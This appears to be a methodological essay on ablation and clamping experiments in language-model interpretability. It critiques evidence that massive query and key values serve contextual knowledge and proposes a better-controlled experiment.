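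Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can recognise such cases in real language models. They planted pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond to unnatural activations. They ran about 1.4 million interventions designed to change an answer, for example from "he" to "she". Switching off the planted pathways showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

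Liu and Chen tested whether successes that used a planted pathway had less natural activations than successes that did not. They measured each altered activation's distance from natural ones and calculated how often a success from the first group had a larger distance than one from the second. Guessing would give 0.5. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures gave between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading successes, which used the planted pathway, were often closer to natural activations.

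Checking later layers worked better. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while keeping later neurons within their range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when individual neurons had left their usual range. In the three larger models, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination of their values was unnatural.

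Successes that depend on out-of-range neurons seem rare in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where they made up at most 0.8% of all successes. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task were suspicious, but only for a search method that could not use the direction the model normally uses. These rates come from interventions that try to produce a particular answer, so they are weak evidence of how often zeroing large channels gives misleading results. A researcher could still test for this by zeroing the channels, holding later neurons within their natural ranges, and checking whether accuracy recovers. If it did, abnormal activity in those neurons would account for at least part of the collapse.

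A simpler precaution is to report how far the altered vectors are from the originals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for Gemma 3. After each intervention, the vector's length was between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original, and its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.99. Changing one token position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while a similar change at the next position restored none. This is good evidence that the first of these positions matters for confidence. The cosine similarity is less reassuring, because 95% of pairs of unaltered vectors had a similarity of at least 0.997, so the measure hardly distinguishes one natural vector from another.

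Zeroing LLaMA2-7B's massive activations rotates the first token's vector by almost 90 degrees and shrinks it to roughly a hundredth of its length. Later layers probably never received a vector like this at that position during training.

### Parts that many tasks need

Even if the altered activations are realistic, a component can be necessary for a task without performing it, just as a computer needs its power supply to add numbers even though the power supply does no arithmetic.

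In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this kind of experiment on a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the processor could still start each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

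| Effect of removing one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No effect on any game | 1,565 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| One or two games fail | 385 |

The 1,560 transistors that every game uses correspond to a general breakdown. The last row is easier to misread, because disabling some transistors stopped only one game. These transistors implement simple operations such as addition, and a game can fail alone because it uses an operation that the others don't, so calling one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. Jonas and Kording expect that such a finding would not generalise to other games. They suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as one mathematical step, instead of running a whole game.

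*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a 2014 parable, makes a similar point using computers damaged with a hammer. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred of them, picks out the few with a specific display problem, and finds that all of those few have a damaged video card. She has correctly found a necessary part, but she still cannot explain how the computer produces a picture.

Li and Subramani looked for the same problem in language models by testing whether a circuit found for one task is specific to that task. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a question about colours mentioned in the prompt, and easy and hard school science questions. Each task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked among the most important 10% in at least half of the examples. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when they disable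 its own circuit than when they disable another task's.

| Units in the circuit | Specificity gap, first selection method | Specificity gap, second selection method |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single feed-forward neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

On most tasks, disabling the task's circuit of heads and blocks did more damage than disabling random components of the same number and type. But disabling another task's circuit did almost as much damage as disabling the task's own, so the circuits mostly contained components used in many tasks. A random control can't detect this because it only tests whether the chosen components matter more than average.

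The shared components in Llama-3.2-3B fit this explanation. All six circuits had 17 components in common, 14 of them feed-forward blocks and three of them attention heads. One of the heads was an attention sink, sending 7.9 times more attention to the start marker than to the rest of the prompt. Addition was partly an exception. Disabling the components unique to its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

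The neuron circuits were much more specific, but they varied greatly from one example to the next. For a typical task, the shared circuit contained on average only about 4% of the neurons selected for any one example, compared with about 80% to 90% for heads and blocks. A specific neuron circuit may therefore describe only a small part of how the model does the task. The conclusion also depends on which unit one disables, since the same models look modular with neurons and much less so with larger components.

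### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they infer what a brain region does from the effects of injury. One approach is to compare how two injuries affect two abilities. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the classic case, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. The same design works for channels. The percentages here are invented and show how much of each skill remains, corrected for chance.

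| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disable channels A | 10% | 90% |
| Disable channels B | 85% | 15% |

The first row alone is a single dissociation, because disabling A impairs task 1 and mostly spares task 2. Task 1 might be more fragile, in which case many kinds of damage would produce the same row. The two rows together are a double dissociation, which fragility alone cannot explain.

To see why, suppose both tasks depend only on some general capacity $r$, and that more capacity never lowers either score. Task 1 does worse with A disabled, so A must leave less capacity than B:

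$$r_A < r_B$$

Accuracy on Task 2 should then be no higher with A disabled than with B disabled. But it is 90% with A disabled and 15% with B disabled, so the two tasks cannot both depend on $r$ alone. *Measuring unconscious cognition* applies the same reasoning to experiments on perception, where two measures that move in opposite directions cannot both rise and fall with a single source of information.

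If zeroing the large channels lowers accuracy on task 1, and zeroing the small channels lowers accuracy on neither task, the experiment shows at most a single dissociation. This result could arise because zeroing the large channels does more damage overall and task 1 is more fragile. A double dissociation would also require a second set of channels that, when zeroed, lowers accuracy on task 2 more than zeroing the large channels does.

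A double dissociation doesn't show that each set of channels serves only one task. Suppose task 1 gets 70% of its signal from channel set A and 30% from set B, while task 2 gets 30% from A and 70% from B. Each task succeeds if at least half of its signal remains. Disabling A then makes task 1 fail but not task 2, and disabling B does the reverse, even though both tasks use both sets.

Psychologists have found similar cases in more realistic models. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reproduces a double dissociation between verbal and spatial memory in a model that has no separate verbal and spatial modules. *Measuring unconscious cognition* relies only on the weaker conclusion that there is more than one source. Inferring modules requires further evidence. *Systemic neuropsychology* also notes that distributed networks can produce double dissociations without separable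 parts. In the microprocessor, disabling one transistor can stop only Donkey Kong and disabling another can stop only Space Invaders, yet neither transistor is specialised for a game.

Experiments on language models have found dissociations too. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 46 tasks and six models, and selects the 0.1% of neurons that matter most for each task. Disabling the neurons for language tasks introduced grammatical errors but mostly preserved reasoning. Disabling those for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. These descriptions come from reading the models' outputs. Accuracy alone would not distinguish a grammatical error from a wrong conclusion.

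Whether two abilities count as dissociated can depend on how researchers define dissociation. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares circuits for the rules of language with circuits for using language in tasks such as reasoning. The two kinds of circuit were dissociated when researchers measured how well one task's circuit could perform another task. Overlap between circuits did not show a clear dissociation, because circuits for the rules of language did not share especially many components with one another.

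A dissociation should also hold when the researcher changes the task's wording or content. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searches for attention heads whose disabling makes a model's writing resemble that of people with particular language disorders. It runs the search separately on two tasks, named Cinderella and sandwich. Of the 18 sets of heads compared, only one produced the intended impairment on both tasks. Disabling most of the others produced the right symptoms only on the task for which they were chosen, so they cannot be general "aphasia heads".

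### When other components compensate

Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other parts of the model may make up for its absence, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this by replacing the output of one attention layer at a time in a seven-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. When a middle layer was disabled, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some attention layers contributed more than before, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the most likely token's logit, lowered it less.

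Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar effects for single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the original loss. The final normalisation caused part of the repair. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which a head directly supplies 0.5. Removing the head leaves 9.5. If the removal also shrinks the vector enough to lower the normalisation divisor by 2%, the logit rises to about 9.7, for a net loss of about 0.3. They roughly estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They recommend either keeping the divisor fixed or avoiding zero ablation, since zeroing a head can change the vector's length a lot.

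The term "self-repair" may give the wrong impression of what happens. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating units were already opposing the disabled component before anyone removed it. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite answer. They then varied the signal in one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict. The contribution of a later unit $r$ was close to a straight line:

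$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the neurons carry their normal signal, 0 when they carry none, and −1 when they carry the signal of the opposite statement. A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ opposes the signal, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. The slope was clearly different from zero in 68 of 81 later units, and negative in 52 of them. The study covers one task at one token position, but seven attention heads in GPT-2 small showed the same pattern on the indirect object task.

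Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues examined, much less than in the earlier work. Both results may be right, because swapping a neuron's signal for its opposite does not necessarily shrink the vector the way removing a head does.

The same framework shows what zeroing does to a channel whose usual value is far from zero. If $m$ is the midpoint between the channel's values on the two paired statements, and $\Delta$ is its value on the partner minus its value on the current statement, clamping the channel to $v$ sets

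$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. On the true statement, zeroing it gives $2(2-0)/(1-3) = -2$, which is twice the normal signal for "false". On the false statement, the result is +2, which is twice the normal signal in the correct direction. Zeroing therefore pushes the model towards "false" both times, and might improve accuracy on false statements. If the two activations were 101 and 99, zeroing would give −100 on the true statement, far outside the range from −1 to 1 in which the straight line held.

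Backup components can also hide a component's importance almost completely. GPT-2 small has three attention heads that help to copy the right name in the indirect object task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that disabling all three changes the original 2.57 margin between the names by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Disabling the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

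Gong and colleagues prove that measures that examine one component at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore disable each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best measure that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method's success depended on which heads were removed, not only on the amount of damage.

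Compensation may be weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues removed attention heads that directly supplied 0.5 of the margin on the indirect object task. Pythia-410M compensated for the entire loss, while Pythia-12B's margin still fell by 0.38. A major reason was that the heads that suppress the right name had much less influence in the larger model, so reducing their suppression could recover less of the margin. On this task, a small loss after ablation is therefore weaker evidence in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-12B that the removed heads are irrelevant.

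### Patterns and the next test

| Observed pattern | Claim it supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls to chance and perplexity on unrelated text rises sharply | The model as a whole needs these activations, or at least cannot run with the replacement values | Restore the channels' usual constant level and remove only their variation |
| Accuracy falls below chance and many answers are invalid | The model can no longer produce the required output | Compare probabilities among the valid options |
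| Accuracy is far below chance but the answers are valid | The model may still have the information and use it the wrong way round | Swap the answers and check whether the result is well above chance on new questions |
| A long or hard task fails while a short or easy one survives | The first task is more sensitive to this damage | Match the tasks for intact accuracy, length and number of steps |
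| Accuracy returns when later neurons stay within their natural ranges | Abnormal activity in later layers caused at least part of the loss | Use replacement values from matched prompts |
| The channels matter more than random ones but affect many tasks equally | The channels support something that these tasks share | Test that shared operation separately |
| Channels A damage task 1 and channels B damage task 2 more than A do | The two tasks do not depend on a single general capacity | Repeat with new versions of both tasks, then test what information each set carries |
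| Disabling the channels has little effect | The model can manage without them while everything else is working | Look for components whose effect grows once the channels are gone, and disable both together |

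## A worked case: query and key channels and contextual knowledge

A language model can answer a question from facts stored in its weights during training (parametric knowledge) or from text in the prompt (contextual knowledge). Jin and colleagues concluded in 2025 that massive values in queries and keys are critical for contextual knowledge and matter much less for parametric knowledge. Their main evidence is a clamping experiment in which accuracy collapsed on tasks they class as contextual and fell less on factual questions. The collapse in accuracy is not enough to establish their conclusion, which is about what the massive values do in the model.

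### One value per head

The main experiment used three models trained to follow instructions: Gemma2-9B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The clamp replaced the highest value in each head's query and key with a global mean, at every token, while the model processed the prompt. In the control, Jin and colleagues replaced between 1 and 20 of the smallest values. The main clamp applied to every head, so even a head with no massive value by their definition had its highest value replaced.

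They chose four contextual tasks. GSM8K has mathematics problems that take two to eight steps, and AQUA-RAT has algebra problems with five answer options. IMDB asks whether a film review is positive or negative. In passkey retrieval, the model has to find a number hidden in meaningless filler. For stored knowledge, they used Cities, a set of 1,496 statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" that the model judges true or false. They also used four sets of 200 yes/no questions about sport, art, technology and celebrities, which a language model wrote and people checked.

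| Task | Gemma2-9B, intact → clamped | Llama3-8B, intact → clamped | Qwen2.5-7B, intact → clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.3% → 15.1% | 76.9% → 4.0% | 86.6% → 16.1% |
| AQUA-RAT | 63.8% → 16.5% | 53.5% → 9.7% | 56.7% → 19.7% |
| Passkey, 6 digits | 100% → 2% | 100% → 9% | 100% → 9% |
| Passkey, 12 digits | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1% |
| IMDB | 94.7% → 1.8% | 95.4% → 11.0% | 96.8% → 6.5% |
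| Cities | 99.7% → 76.4% | 99.4% → 88.2% | 97.7% → 81.5% |

Replacing the smallest values never lowered a score in the main comparison by more than 1.2 points. A few published percentages do not fit the stated number of questions. For example, Llama3-8B's clamped score of 74.9% on the technology questions would mean 149.8 correct answers out of 200. These figures may be averages over several runs or come from other sample sizes, and the discrepancy is far too small to affect the overall pattern.

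### Film reviews without a verdict

Guessing would score about 50% on IMDB, so losing the ability to judge a review cannot by itself explain clamped scores between 1.8% and 11%. If the models guessed whenever they gave a usable answer, then Gemma gave one for only about 4% of reviews, Llama for about 22% and Qwen for about 13%.

The outputs that Jin and colleagues published support this explanation. Gemma offered to help the user brainstorm a film idea. Llama wrote what looks like another review and, in one case, a garbled version of its instructions. Qwen proposed a scene in which a character called Lena discusses Ingmar Bergman at a film festival, perhaps in Stockholm.

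One of the reviews printed in the paper is about a Swedish film whose heroine is called Lena, and it mentions Stockholm and Bergman. If that review was the prompt for Qwen's answer, the clamped model carried several details from it into the answer but failed to follow the instruction. That would count against the idea that the clamp stops a model from using the content of its prompt. Comparing the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" would show whether the model could still tell good reviews from bad ones.

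A smaller experiment has the same problem. It used questions such as "A > B, B > C, what is the relation between A and C?" with three answer options. Qwen's accuracy fell from about 77% to 3% (the paper prints 0.77% and 0.03%, apparently by mistake). Guessing would give 33%, so the model must have given many unusable answers or consistently chosen wrong ones.

Perplexity also rose on the contextual tasks. In Llama3-8B, it went from 3.2 to 10.3 on AQUA-RAT and from 8.4 to 112.6 on IMDB. With the small-value control, it was 3.3 and 8.9. The published examples list a perplexity for each output, so Jin and colleagues seem to have measured it on the models' own writing. They note a weakness of this measure, which is that an answer that repeated one phrase over and over had a perplexity of only 2.99.

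Besides perplexity, they measured how varied the outputs were, using the share of adjacent word pairs that are distinct. Gemma's score on IMDB fell from 0.81 to 0.09, so its answers there must have been extremely repetitive. On GSM8K its score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 while accuracy fell to 15%, so repetition cannot explain the drop in accuracy. The main text gives about 0.1 for Llama3-8B on IMDB, but the appendix gives 0.67, and the lower figure may be Gemma's.

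All these measurements come from the contextual tasks. Without perplexity on unrelated text, or the same measurements for Cities, it is hard to tell how much the clamp damaged the models in general.

### How much stored knowledge survived

Cities has only two possible answers, so a clamped score of 76% reflects much less knowledge than it seems to. The next table corrects the scores on the five factual tests for guessing, assuming that half of the correct answers are "true" or "yes".

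| Share of the intact advantage over guessing that remains | Gemma2-9B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 53% | 77% | 66% |
| Sport | 57% | 54% | 53% |
| Art | 53% | 32% | 42% |
| Technology | 71% | 59% | 53% |
| Celebrities | 75% | 51% | 48% |

On average, the clamped models lost about 44% of their advantage over guessing. On their project page, Jin and colleagues describe the loss on stored facts as only 15–20%, but the drops before correcting for guessing range from 9 to 29.5 percentage points.

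The correction depends on the balance of true and false labels, which the paper does not report. If 60% of the Cities statements were false, always answering "false" would score 60%, and Gemma would have kept 41% of its advantage over that strategy instead of 53%. Unusable answers would raise the estimate. If Gemma gave no usable answer to 10% of the statements, it would have been right on about 85% of the rest and kept 70% of its advantage on those.

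The two groups of tasks still differ under any of these assumptions. The clamped models scored at or below the guessing rate of 20% on AQUA-RAT and almost never found the passkey, yet they kept a good part of their factual knowledge. But both kinds of task suffered, so the difference is one of degree. It is also a single dissociation, because there was no second set of channels for which clamping damaged stored facts more than the contextual tasks.

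### Steps, copying and length

The contextual tasks also differ from the factual ones in how many things have to go right. A Cities statement needs one judgement, whereas a mathematics problem needs several steps in a row. Suppose that the clamp leaves each step intact as often as it leaves a fact from Cities intact, and that a typical GSM8K problem takes five steps. The expected score is then

$$\text{clamped score} = \text{intact score} \times (\text{share kept on Cities})^5$$

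| Model | Share kept on Cities | Expected GSM8K score | Actual GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 53% | 3% | 15% |
| Llama3-8B | 77% | 21% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 11% | 16% |

This model is crude, because a step of arithmetic may be more or less fragile than a fact about a city. Still, it shows that the damage to stored facts, repeated over five steps, would more than account for the GSM8K collapse in Gemma and Qwen. Llama lost more than the calculation predicts, so something else must have contributed there.

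GSM8K is also an awkward test of contextual knowledge because a model needs stored arithmetic to solve the problems. Jin and colleagues took their 1,000 problems from the dataset's public training set, so the models may have seen some of them before.

Passkey retrieval has only one step, so the number of steps cannot explain its collapse. However, the task tests only whether the model can find a number and copy it, which is narrower than contextual understanding. According to the paper's appendix, the task does not require understanding the text.

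The scoring could also make the failure on the passkey task look more complete than it is. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, and each digit has the same independent chance of being right, a score of 9% on six digits implies that the model copies about 67% of digits correctly, since $0.67^6 \approx 0.09$. The same chance would give 0.8% on 12 digits, close to the clamped Qwen's 1%. But the models may have copied nothing in most cases, since they sometimes could not respond, according to the appendix. Reporting the share of correct digits would distinguish these possibilities.

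Prompt length is a weaker explanation. A clamp that mainly disrupted attention over long distances would do more harm on IMDB than on Cities, because film reviews are often a few hundred words long and a Cities statement fits on one line. But the inequality problems are about as short as the Cities statements, and Qwen's accuracy on them fell to 3%.

### Four replacement values and a mild control

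Jin and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with other replacement values. In Llama3-8B, GSM8K accuracy was 4.0% with the global mean, 1.6% with zero and 2.7% with the minimum. In Gemma2-9B, it was 15.1% with the global mean, 14.3% with zero, 15.2% with the minimum and 14.7% with the maximum. They present this agreement as a sign that the result does not depend on which replacement value is used.

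The global mean is usually close to zero, so the first two results should agree anyway. The other two are harder to interpret because the paper does not define which values the minimum and maximum cover. If the maximum covers the whole query tensor, clamping to it writes an enormous number into the chosen channel, which is a very different change from writing zero. Yet the accuracy is almost the same, possibly because all four replacements push the models so close to the lowest possible score that their accuracies barely differ.

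Even stranger, the control that wrote the maximum into Gemma's smallest channels left GSM8K accuracy at 81.4%, against 81.3% for the intact model. If that maximum came from the whole tensor, then very large values in the wrong channels did no harm, which would be an important result. If it came from a smaller part of the tensor, the change may have been small.

The experiments did not include clamping channels to their means, which would have tested a rival explanation. A steady query channel can create an attention sink when the matching key channel has an unusual value at the first token. Clamping the query channel to zero removes the sink, and the heads start to mix in information from other tokens. Clamping it to its own mean would keep the sink, because the channel would still add its usual amount to every query's attention score for the first token. If accuracy then recovered, the massive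 values would be keeping attention in its normal pattern and would not need to carry information about the particular text.

The small-value control cannot rule this out either, and it changes attention scores even less than it appears to. An attention score is a sum of products of query and key channels. If the largest channel is ten times the typical size in both the query and the key, its product is 100 times the typical one. Clamping 20 of the smallest channels would therefore change the score by less than a fifth as much as clamping the largest one, even if all 20 products had the same sign. The control shows that the models can tolerate losing a few small channels, but it doesn't show what an equally large change to attention would do elsewhere.

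### Prompts that contradict stored facts

The best evidence for the contextual interpretation comes from another test, in which Jin and colleagues put a false sentence before each Cities question. In one prompt, they wrote that geographical knowledge had changed and New York was now in the United Kingdom, then asked whether New York was still in the United States. They counted the real-world fact as correct. The intact Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50%, and both did clearly better with their massive values clamped.

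General damage that pushed every ability towards guessing would not produce this result, because it would leave a model at 50% or make it worse. The clamped models could still retrieve many of the facts, and the false sentence misled them less than the intact ones. This is good evidence that the clamp weakened the effect of the added sentence more than it did recall.

The paper treats the intact models' 50% as random guessing, but a model that always answered from the added false sentence could get the same score. Suppose half of the questions name the city's real country, half name a wrong one, and the added sentence always places the city in some third country. A model that relies on that sentence would answer "no" every time, which is wrong for the first half and right for the second. If this is what happened, the intact models used the context well and were marked wrong for doing so on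 half of the questions.

The balance of correct answers matters here too. If the correct answer was usually "yes", a clamped model that tended to answer "yes" regardless of the question would score above 50% without using any geographic knowledge. Separate scores for the "yes" and "no" questions would show whether this happened.

Even if the clamped models did rely on stored facts, there are three possible explanations for why the false sentence did not change their answers. The massive values might specifically serve knowledge given in the prompt, as Jin and colleagues believe. The clamp might weaken attention to earlier text in general, so that the model processes the final question but loses much of the text before it. Or overriding a familiar fact may be an ability that many kinds of moderate damage would disrupt first. Applying an equally disruptive clamp to other channels would test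 this third explanation. It would also help to ask the clamped model which country the first sentence mentioned. If it could answer, the information was still available to the model, but the model was not using it to answer the original question.

### Evidence from quantization

Jin and colleagues also tested three quantization methods, which shrink a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, on Llama3-8B. Two of them, AWQ and SmoothQuant, protect large values or the most important weights, and the model largely maintained its accuracy on all the tasks. With GPTQ, which does not protect massive values, accuracy on GSM8K and AQUA-RAT fell to about 75% of its original level, while accuracy on the stored-fact tasks stayed about the same.

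This fits their conclusion but adds little support for it, because the methods differ in other ways. SmoothQuant reduces both weights and activations to 8 bits. GPTQ and AWQ compress only the weights, typically to fewer bits, so neither rounds the queries and keys directly. AWQ is therefore a fairer comparison with GPTQ than SmoothQuant is, but it protects important weights throughout the model, including many outside the query and key matrices. The two tasks where performance fell most also involve long calculations, in which small errors can accumulate. A more direct test would round only the massive query and key channels in one run and an equal number of other query and key channels in another, with the same rounding error in both.

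### Large channels or slow channels

Massive values tend to sit in the channels that RoPE rotates slowly, so clamping the largest channels mostly clamps slow ones. The damage could come from losing large values, from losing slow channels, or from both. Barbero and colleagues suspected that slow channel pairs carry meaning.

Research on retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, is relevant to this question. Bayram identifies these heads in the test with a code hidden in a long passage, by recording which ones attend most strongly to the code just before the answer. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, between 4% and 9% of heads qualified. Disabling all 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B cut recall of the code from 1.00 to 0.00, while disabling 87 random other heads left it at 1.00. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling 58 retrieval heads cut recall to 0.58.

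Chiang and Yogatama (2025) had already masked channels by rotation speed inside retrieval heads. Bayram reports that masking the slow channels made their models worse at answering questions about long texts, while masking the fast ones did not. Masking the slow channels also hurt performance on GSM8K, which is not a long-context task.

Bayram added controls and varied the number of channels. These results are for OLMo-2-7B with a passage of 4,096 tokens and the same number of channels set to zero in each of the model's 30 strongest retrieval heads.

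| Channels at zero, out of 128 | Recall, slowest channels | Recall, random channels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Slow channels seem to be much more important for this task than other channels, since disabling 32 slow channels does far more damage than disabling 32 random ones. But the other channels also matter to some extent. Disabling 64 random channels (last row) does far more damage than disabling the 16 slowest, even though the random set contains, on average, only 8 of those 16.

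Bayram suggests that the slow channels are needed because they encode position over long distances. The rotation speeds point to a somewhat different explanation. OLMo-2 uses a RoPE base of 500,000, so the fastest of the 16 pairs that make up the 32 slowest channels turns by

$$500{,}000^{-96/128} \times 4096 \approx 0.22 \text{ radians}$$

over the whole passage, or about 12 degrees. The other 15 pairs turn even less. These channels can hardly tell one position from another within 4,096 tokens. What they can do is let a query match a key by its content, wherever in the passage the key is. This is closer to the suggestion that slow pairs carry meaning, and it would also explain why a model needs them to find a passkey.

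The same study also checks for general damage, which the massive-value experiment does not. With the 16 slowest channels disabled in the retrieval heads, OLMo's perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.9%, from 2.17 to 2.19, while recall fell by 11.5%. In Qwen, perplexity rose by 10%. So the channels are fairly specific to retrieval in OLMo and less so in Qwen. However, a perplexity of 2.17 is very low for prose, which suggests that the text was unusually easy to predict. The perplexity check also disabled only 16 channels, so it does not rule out wider damage in the more dramatic 32-channel experiment.

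### A comparison with norm

Bayram's conclusion that rotation speed matters more than size comes from runs with 16 channels disabled in each head. OLMo's recall was 0.885 with the slowest channels disabled, 1.00 with the highest-norm channels disabled and 0.985 with the lowest-norm channels disabled. The Qwen comparison is more convincing because the effect is much larger. Zeroing the slowest channels cut recall by 0.69 on average over three random seeds, while zeroing the highest-norm channels left it near 1.00.

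However, the norm in this comparison is the sum of the absolute weights that produce a query channel, whereas a massive value is a large activation. The two can differ because small weights may multiply a few very large inputs, and the contributions of large weights may cancel. The result shows that weight norm is a poor guide to the channels that retrieval needs, but it leaves open whether activation size is a better one. The norm comparison also covers only 16 channels per head, so there is no high-norm result to compare with the recall of 0.18 for 32 slow channels.

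The choice of heads also affects the results. In Qwen2.5-14B, disabling slow channels in 30% of the retrieval heads lowered recall by only 0.045, but doing so in half of them lowered it by 0.585, and in all of them by 0.975. An experiment that covered too few heads could easily have missed the effect. In Mistral-7B, disabling slow channels in the heads classified as non-retrieval reduced recall to zero, which suggested that the effect was not specific to retrieval heads. When Bayram classified the heads by a stricter test, disabling slow channels in the non-retrieval heads left recall at 1.00.

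Zeroing slow channels in half of the detected retrieval heads reduced recall in all five models tested. The size of the effect varies with the method used to find the heads, so Bayram does not claim to know which model depends most on slow channels. Most of the additional runs used a single random seed, and every experiment used the same artificial task of recalling a code. The results are good evidence that copying from a long text depends on slow channels in retrieval heads, but much weaker evidence about sentiment, arithmetic or contextual knowledge in general.

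There is also a problem with treating the size of a query channel as a cause in its own right. Multiplying both members of a rotary pair by a constant $c$ in the queries, and dividing them by $c$ in the keys, leaves every attention score unchanged:

$$(c\,q) \cdot \left(\frac{k}{c}\right) = q \cdot k$$

A query value of 40 and a key value of 0.5 have a product of 20, and so do a query value of 4 and a key value of 5. A researcher could build such a change into the weights and get a model that behaves identically but has different massive values. (Where several query heads share a key, they must all use the same constant.) Only the product affects attention, and because of the softmax, only its differences between tokens matter. A more meaningful measure of a pair's size is therefore how much its contribution varies across the earlier tokens $j$:

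$$\text{spread}_p = \text{SD}_j\left(\frac{q_i^{(p)} \cdot k_j^{(p)}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $q_i^{(p)}$ and $k_j^{(p)}$ are the two-channel query and key for pair $p$ after rotation. The researcher would average the result over many query tokens $i$.

### A redesigned experiment

A better experiment would use tasks that differ in little besides where the answer comes from. Yes/no questions about the locations of cities, including an invented city called Velm, would work well, since a model can answer the same question from stored knowledge or from the prompt. All prompts would have the same length and the same amount of irrelevant filler, and half of the correct answers would be "yes".

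| Start of the prompt | Question after the filler | Source of the fact | Needed from before the filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant sentence | Is Lodz in Poland? | Weights | Nothing |
| The city is Lodz. | Is the city in Poland? | Weights | A name |
| Velm is in Poland. | Is Velm in Poland? | Prompt | A fact |

The second prompt separates two ideas that the original experiment combines. The model has to look back to find the city's name, but the fact about its location still comes from the weights. The researcher would keep only questions that the intact model answers correctly, vary the filler from a few words to several thousand, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" so that badly formatted answers are not mistaken for ignorance. Perplexity on separate text would show any general damage.

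To separate the effect of size from that of rotation speed, the researcher would choose slow pairs and fast pairs with the same spread and disable each set in the same heads. If very large spreads occur only among slow pairs, the comparison would have to use pairs of moderate spread. Disabling several random sets of pairs from the same layers would show how much the results vary by chance.

If only the third prompt fails, the disabled channels are particularly important for facts stated in the prompt, which would give much stronger support to the conclusion of Jin and colleagues. If the second and third fail together, the channels help the model retrieve information from earlier text, whether a fact or just a name. If they fail together only when the filler is long, the failure is due to distance. If all three prompts fail and perplexity on separate text rises sharply, the clamp has damaged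 the model too broadly to show anything about contextual knowledge.

If clamping slow pairs does more damage than clamping fast pairs of equal spread, then rotation speed matters beyond the size of a pair's effect on attention. If the damage is the same, the effect on attention is enough to explain the results, and massive values matter because their products vary a lot between tokens.

Finally, the researcher would clamp the chosen query channels to zero in one run and to their means in another, measuring the means before rotation and leaving the keys unchanged. Clamping to the mean keeps any fixed preference for particular keys, such as an attention sink, but removes differences between queries. If the third prompt works again with the mean, the model needed the fixed preference. If it still fails while the first prompt succeeds, the model needs those channels to vary with the query to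 find the right fact in the prompt.
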